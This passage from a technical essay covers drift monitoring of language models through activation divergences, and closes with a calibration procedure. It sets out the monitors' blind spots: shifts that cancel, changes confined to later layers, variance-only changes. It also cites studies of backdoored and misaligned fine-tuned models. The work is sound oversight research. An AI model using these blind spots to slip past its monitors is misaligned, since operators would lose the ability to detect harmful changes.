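Comparing activations on fixed prompts does not detect changes in the inputs users send. If users switch from asking for homework help to asking for help with hacking, but the model stays the same, every paired difference is still zero. The comparison may also miss a change in the model that appears only on inputs outside the stored set.

An operator who has kept the old version can also replay a sample of recent traffic through it. Comparing the old version's activations on old and new traffic isolates the change in inputs, and comparing the two versions' activations on the new traffic isolates the change in the model. Both versions must process exactly the same text, including the same answer, because they would otherwise generate different answers. Replaying also requires permission to store users' prompts and extra computation for every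 prompt in the sample.

The two divergences need not add up to the one the live monitor measures. Suppose a coordinate has variance 1, and the changes in the inputs and the model each shift its mean by 1. Each change alone produces a divergence of 0.5 nats, but together they produce 2 nats. If the model change shifts the mean by −1 instead, the live divergence is zero and the monitor detects no drift, although both the inputs and the model have changed.

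If every request begins with the same system prompt, that part of live traffic does work like a fixed prompt. Its activations are the same for all users, because a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point. These activations can be informative. In all four of their models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret word most often from tokens that come before the user's message. An operator could check such tokens continuously with almost no extra computation.

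### One direction or the whole distribution

If activations have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and fine-tuning shifts the mean of one coordinate by half a standard deviation, the true KL divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. With 10,000 points per sample, the unregularised Gaussian estimate has a null value of about 1,421 nats, more than 11,000 times as large.

A test on only the coordinate that shifted would still detect the change easily. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of √(2/10,000) = 0.0141, so the shift of 0.5 is about 35 standard errors.

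This comparison slightly understates how well the KL estimate can detect drift, because a known null value can be subtracted from it. The scatter from one pair of samples to the next, about 1.2 nats, then limits detection. The shift raises the estimate by only 0.21 nats, so it is still undetectable. But nearly all the scatter comes from the covariance part. The mean part varies by only 0.02 nats, so an operator who reports the two parts separately would detect the shift at about 11 standard deviations.

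The next table compares three changes. Each detection figure is the size of the signal divided by its scatter when nothing has changed.

| Change | True KL (nats) | Average of one chosen coordinate | Mean part of KL | Whole KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 0.5 in one coordinate | 0.125 | 35 if it is the right one, otherwise 0 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Mean moves by 0.01 in all 4,096 | 0.205 | 0.7 | 17 | 0.3 |
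| Variance doubles in 50 and halves in another 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Measures of the whole distribution are better at detecting the second and third changes. When the mean moves slightly in every coordinate, the shift in any single coordinate is too small to detect, but the mean term of the KL adds up all 4,096 shifts. When only the variances change, persona vectors and trait-space monitoring read zero because they track averages.

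An operator who doesn't know the direction of a mean shift can estimate it from the data. In the first example, the operator could use half of each sample to estimate the direction and the other half to test for a shift along it. The estimated direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36 to the true one, but the measured shift along it would still be about 9 standard errors.

### Movement without harm and harm without movement

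Even when we know the model has changed, the size of the change is a poor guide to the harm. In Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuning on correct medical advice caused a larger shift in the power-seeking reading than harmful advice then added. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying examples from earlier ones. The networks kept their performance on the earlier tasks even though their internal representations of those tasks gradually changed.

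When Minder and colleagues retrained their harmful-advice models with unrelated chat data mixed in, the trace became harder to read, but most of the misalignment remained. They scored how readable the trace was, not how far the activations had moved, so a divergence might have detected the change more reliably.

The activations at one layer can stay the same even when the model's behaviour changes completely. If fine-tuning alters only layers 17 to 32, a monitor at layer 16 will measure no difference on any fixed prompt. An operator who records a middle layer should therefore also record a late layer or the outputs.

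*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found a strong correlation between changes in behaviour and changes in how far apart a model's activations are for examples and counterexamples of a concept. Supervised fine-tuning tended to change both, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers tended to preserve both. In ordinary training, movement of the activations along relevant directions is therefore reasonable evidence that behaviour has changed, but behavioural tests are needed to determine whether the change is harmful.

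### What a detector is responding to

A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, most of which read a model's hidden states. It scored each by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Four of the six datasets put the answer text into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a baseline that used only the wording of the answers scored 0.98. Across the four datasets, this baseline's score explained 81% of the variation in the detectors' scores. On the other two, where the models wrote their own answers, it explained 8%. All 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on one of those, RAGTruth. Two trained probes reached about 0.91 on the other, HaluBench, so hidden states do contain some useful information.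 But a high score on HaluEval may reflect only how the dataset was built.

A drift monitor could make the same mistake. If a simple classifier can distinguish last month's prompts from this month's by their words alone, a divergence between the activations is expected and is not evidence that the model has changed.

Controls are just as important when the model is known to have changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with backdoors activated by secret triggers. For each model, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method of inspecting the weights ranked the trigger at or near the top of the vocabulary for some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The method had found a word the model learned to read during fine-tuning,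 whether or not that word activated a backdoor.

### A calibration procedure

Before trusting a divergence, an operator can test it on cases where the answer is known. The first four steps need only reference data, and the operator can do them before starting the monitor.

1. Compare the reference with itself. Measure the null value and its spread from a few hundred random splits of the reference documents, with groups of the size the monitor will use. Then compare whole periods, such as one ordinary week with another, and take the alarm threshold from those, because they also include the normal variation in traffic.

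2. Repeat this at several sample sizes, such as 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 documents. Once the samples are large enough, the null value should roughly halve each time the size doubles. Later, compute any suspected drift at the same sizes. If it is 0.9 nats at 5,000 documents and 0.6 at 10,000, the part that shrinks with sample size accounts for 0.3 of the 0.6, which leaves an estimated drift of 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3 nats. If the reading simply halves, it is probably all sampling error.

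3. Sweep γ over several powers of ten and record the null value and its spread at each. Choose γ before looking at new data, or correct the threshold for having tried several. A change that shows up only at small γ lies in low-variance directions, where numerical noise can also appear, so run the same model twice on the production hardware to see how large that noise is.

4. Plant shifts of known size. Add a fixed vector to one half of the reference activations, stretch their variance along some directions, or replace 1% of the documents with ones on a new topic. Try high-variance directions, random ones and any directions of special concern. Find the smallest change that raises the alarm in 80% of runs. For a roughly Gaussian reading and a two-sided 5% test, Kaplan puts this at 2.8 standard errors. A silent monitor can then rule out shifts of the kinds tested above that size, with a known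 chance of being wrong. To test the whole system, plant changes in the model too, by fine-tuning copies on data with known shares of harmful answers.

5. When an alarm comes, run input-matched controls. Replay the new traffic through the old version to see how much of the divergence the inputs explain, and run both versions on the same text to measure what the model contributes. If the model has been fine-tuned, train a second copy on harmless data of the same size and format, and repeat each run with another random seed. Blame the content of the training data only if the original fine-tune differs from the harmless one by clearly more than the seeds differ from each other, and test the model's behaviour before calling the change harmful.
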